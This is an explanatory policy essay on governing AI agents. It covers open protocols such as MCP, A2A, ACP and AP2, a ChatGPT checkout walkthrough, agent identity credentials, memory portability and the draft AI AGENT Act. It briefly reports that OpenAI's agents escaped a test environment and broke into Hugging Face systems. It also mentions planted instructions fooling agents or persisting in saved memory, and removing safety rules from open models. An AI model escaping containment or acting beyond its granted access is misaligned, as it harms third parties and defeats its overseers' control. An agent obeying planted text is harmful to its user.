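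Companies build in rules that make a model refuse harmful requests, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that the same methods let a company police its users' lawful behaviour. A user with full control of an open model can remove the rules altogether. So the more completely an agent answers to its user, the more society has to rely on controls outside the agent, such as websites that can refuse it access and courts that can find its owner.

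### Open protocols

User-controlled agents also need a way to connect to services without negotiating with each one. If 10 agents each need a custom link to 100 services, engineers have to build 1,000 links. With a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging messages, each agent and each service implements the rules once, for a total of 110 implementations.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. A calendar service, for example, describes the functions it offers and the information each one needs, and any agent that follows MCP can call those functions. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) followed in April 2025 and standardises how agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A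 joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside apps.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Who runs or backs it | Where gatekeeping could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Agents' connections to tools and data | Its maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation | An assistant's maker chooses which services to offer |
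| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other and hand over tasks | The Agentic AI Foundation | Whoever runs popular directories of agents |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Product data, checkout and payment | OpenAI and Stripe | The assistant ranks the products |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a user authorised a payment | Google, PayPal and other companies | Whoever holds the user's payment credentials |

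MCP and A2A now belong to the same foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 as a neutral home for such projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the new foundation's technical committee, which reviews new projects, has one seat for each of the eight highest-paying members. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) names them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because competitors share the committee, one company will find it hard to bend a protocol to its own advantage. But none of the eight represents consumers, and they may agree on things that suit all of them.

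The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) decide its technical direction. The project gives these roles to individuals rather than companies, to prevent capture by any one organisation. But the lead maintainers can appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on proposals. David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who became the second lead in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), both work for Anthropic. That gives the company influence over how the protocol develops, but no power to stop anyone from using it.

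Influence over a protocol matters less than control of a popular product that uses it. OpenAI can comply fully with MCP and still decide which services ChatGPT suggests.

### One purchase from request to payment

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with Etsy sellers in the United States. Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT then for a handmade teapot under $50:

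1. **Search.** Sellers have already supplied data about their products. ChatGPT ranks the matching teapots by relevance and shows them to her.
2. **Basket.** She presses "Buy". ChatGPT sends the seller's system her choice and address, and the system returns the total, say $44 with delivery.
3. **Permission to pay.** She confirms the total and chooses a card. OpenAI asks the seller's payment processor for a token, a code that stands in for the card number. The token works once, for this seller, for up to $44, and soon expires.
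4. **Order.** ChatGPT sends the order and the token to the seller. As Digital Transactions explains, the seller can accept or decline, and takes the payment through its usual processor.
5. **Delivery.** The seller ships the teapot and handles any complaint.

The token protects her even if planted text fools the model, because nobody can use it to pay another shop or to spend $400. It is weaker as proof that she agreed, because the seller has to trust OpenAI's record of her click.

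Google's AP2 aims for stronger proof. In the design published in September 2025, the user signs the final basket cryptographically, so the seller and the bank can check that she approved these goods at this price. For purchases made while she is away, she signs rules in advance, such as "a teapot under $50 by Friday".

A signature on an agent's rules proves that the agent followed them, but not that it chose well. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books a much more expensive room than the user expected. The AI AGENT Act doesn't settle whether the user, the seller, the platform or the agent's provider should bear such a loss.

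OpenAI is now moving from Instant Checkout to a model in which ChatGPT helps people find products and merchants keep control of the checkout, according to *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026). Sellers regain some control over the sale, but ChatGPT still ranks the products. OpenAI's possible gatekeeping position comes from ChatGPT's audience, which was more than 700 million people a week when Instant Checkout launched. Any other assistant can use the same open protocol without gaining that audience.

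### Proving who an agent is

A website that wants to treat agents differently from people, or one agent differently from another, has to recognise them. It can't rely on the user-agent string, because an agent can send the same one as an ordinary browser, as Comet did with Chrome's. A signed request is much harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the agent uses to sign each request. The site uses the public key to check that the request came from that operator and that nobody altered the signed parts.

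The signature identifies the operator, but the site also needs to know whether a user sent the agent. Pattison and colleagues suggest extending existing login standards, such as the one behind "sign in with" buttons, so that an agent carries a credential linking it to a user and listing what it may do. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent would show only that someone had authorised it.

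Such credentials would let sites tell welcome agents from unwelcome ones. Programs that collect training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025, according to figures that Pattison and colleagues cite from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. A site that can't distinguish the two may block both. With credentials, a site could also trace a fraudulent order to the company behind the agent. But they do little against agents that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that agents must sign their requests would hardly have stopped the roughly 700 agents that took part.

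The same credentials make rivals easier to exclude, which gave Perplexity a commercial reason not to identify its agent to Amazon. They could also help a platform sabotage an agent it admits. Lin and colleagues point out that a platform trying to mislead an agent is at a disadvantage because it doesn't know which model it is facing. Kapoor and colleagues want credentials to state an agent's underlying architecture and core capabilities, which would help a platform mislead it. A credential that named a responsible company and certified a safety standard would support accountability with less risk.

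Pattison and colleagues therefore pair the agent's duty to identify itself with duties for platforms. A platform would have to disclose which agents it blocks and why, and could restrict them only in response to concrete risks and by the least restrictive means. Without those duties, requiring agents to identify themselves would mostly help the platforms.

Whoever issues or checks the credentials gains power too. Under Warner's draft, a provider must register with the FTC before its agents can use a platform's interface, and the FTC can remove it from the register. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and thinks the registration rule may rely on more independence than the FTC now has. The draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register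 as companies do. That would burden the kind of user-controlled agent that Kapoor and colleagues want.

### Taking an assistant's memory elsewhere

Users may stay with a disloyal agent because they don't want to lose the memory it has built up, even if a loyal one is available. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to apply data portability rules to agents from the start.

Goodman traces such rules to telephone numbers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made landline companies let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider, and the regulator later extended this to mobile phones. A number works equally well on any network. Some of an assistant's memory, such as the user's shoe size, allergies and past conversations, would also transfer easily. But an assistant may also have learned that its user asks for "something cheap" and then returns the cheapest items. The user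 couldn't take that knowledge to a new assistant if the old one never recorded it.

A useful portability rule would cover the inferences an assistant has stored about its user as well as what the user typed, and would require a format that other assistants can read. That would let a new assistant start with a reasonably good picture of the user, though perhaps not as good as the old assistant's. Transfers also carry risks, because a saved memory may contain other people's private messages, or planted instructions that would carry over to the new assistant.

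An earlier Warner bill, the ACCESS Act of 2025, would let users move their data from platforms that earn income from it and have more than 100 million monthly American users, according to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. The draft AI AGENT Act covers services with more than 50 million American customers, including AI services, so a large assistant might have to admit a rival's agent. The rival could then copy whatever the user can see there, but not inferences about the user that the assistant doesn't show.

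### The case for new rules

In a paper published on 16 July 2026, Pattison and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to useful agents is no longer technical, because agents can do much of what users want but platforms can still shut them out under laws written for simpler bots. Kolt and Lazar worked on both this paper and the one on agent advocates, so neither paper is independent support for the other.

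Their central claim is that a person who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient, exercising the patient's authority without gaining any of their own. One objection is that a streaming service may forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They answer that the friend gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent doesn't watch films and was never a potential customer.

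That holds for the agent but not always for its provider, which may gain data or commission from the visit. Agents can also cost a site more to serve than people do. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human. They propose allowing limits based on such costs.

They are less sympathetic to concerns about lost advertising revenue, and point out that people may lawfully use ad blockers. But a website may also turn away visitors who use one, so the comparison shows that an agent can be lawful, not that a site must serve it. Their better answer is new ways to pay, such as content licences or small payments that agents negotiate, though these are still developing.

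Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit set aside Amazon's injunction, which removed one of the legal threats they describe. Platforms can still block agents or sue over their terms of service, so the case for legislation remains.

The AI AGENT Act would create a right that no American court has granted, by requiring platforms above the threshold to give users' agents an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with access equivalent to what their own agents get. Unlike Google under the Android order, platforms could charge for heavy use, in proportion to its cost and risk. They could also set security standards, but the June draft would require them to publish those standards and a report on every refusal of access. A rejected provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated.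 In late July, the bill was before the Senate's commerce committee.

### The risk of fixing standards too early

The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to identify open protocols for agents or write model standards where none exist. But the field is changing quickly. A2A had no stable version until March 2026, almost a year after its launch, and OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout within seven months. An agency that endorsed either one at launch would soon have had to start again.

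The bill may already favour one design, because it envisages agents connecting through a separate interface where platforms can check them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. If a platform could meet its duty by providing the separate interface, it might feel freer to block every agent that uses the ordinary website, and users would then depend on how well the platform maintained that interface.

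The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* make a general argument for applying existing laws while evidence accumulates, because premature rules can do irreversible harm. Goodman agrees that much of the technology Warner's bill requires doesn't exist yet, but thinks the bill could still work if public institutions are strong enough to push the technology's development.

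NIST has begun a voluntary initiative on agent standards, which the National Law Review describes as industry-led. A critic quoted by PYMNTS finds it far too slow and says that standards follow dominance. If he is right, the companies with the most users will set the standards during any delay.

The bill's duties not to profit at the user's expense and not to favour one's own agent will make sense whatever software agents run on, but message formats and signing methods will change. Legislators could therefore put the duties in the statute and let NIST revise the list of protocols. The duty of loyalty would still be hard to enforce until someone can test for it, but the statute would give certifiers and researchers a legal standard to test against.
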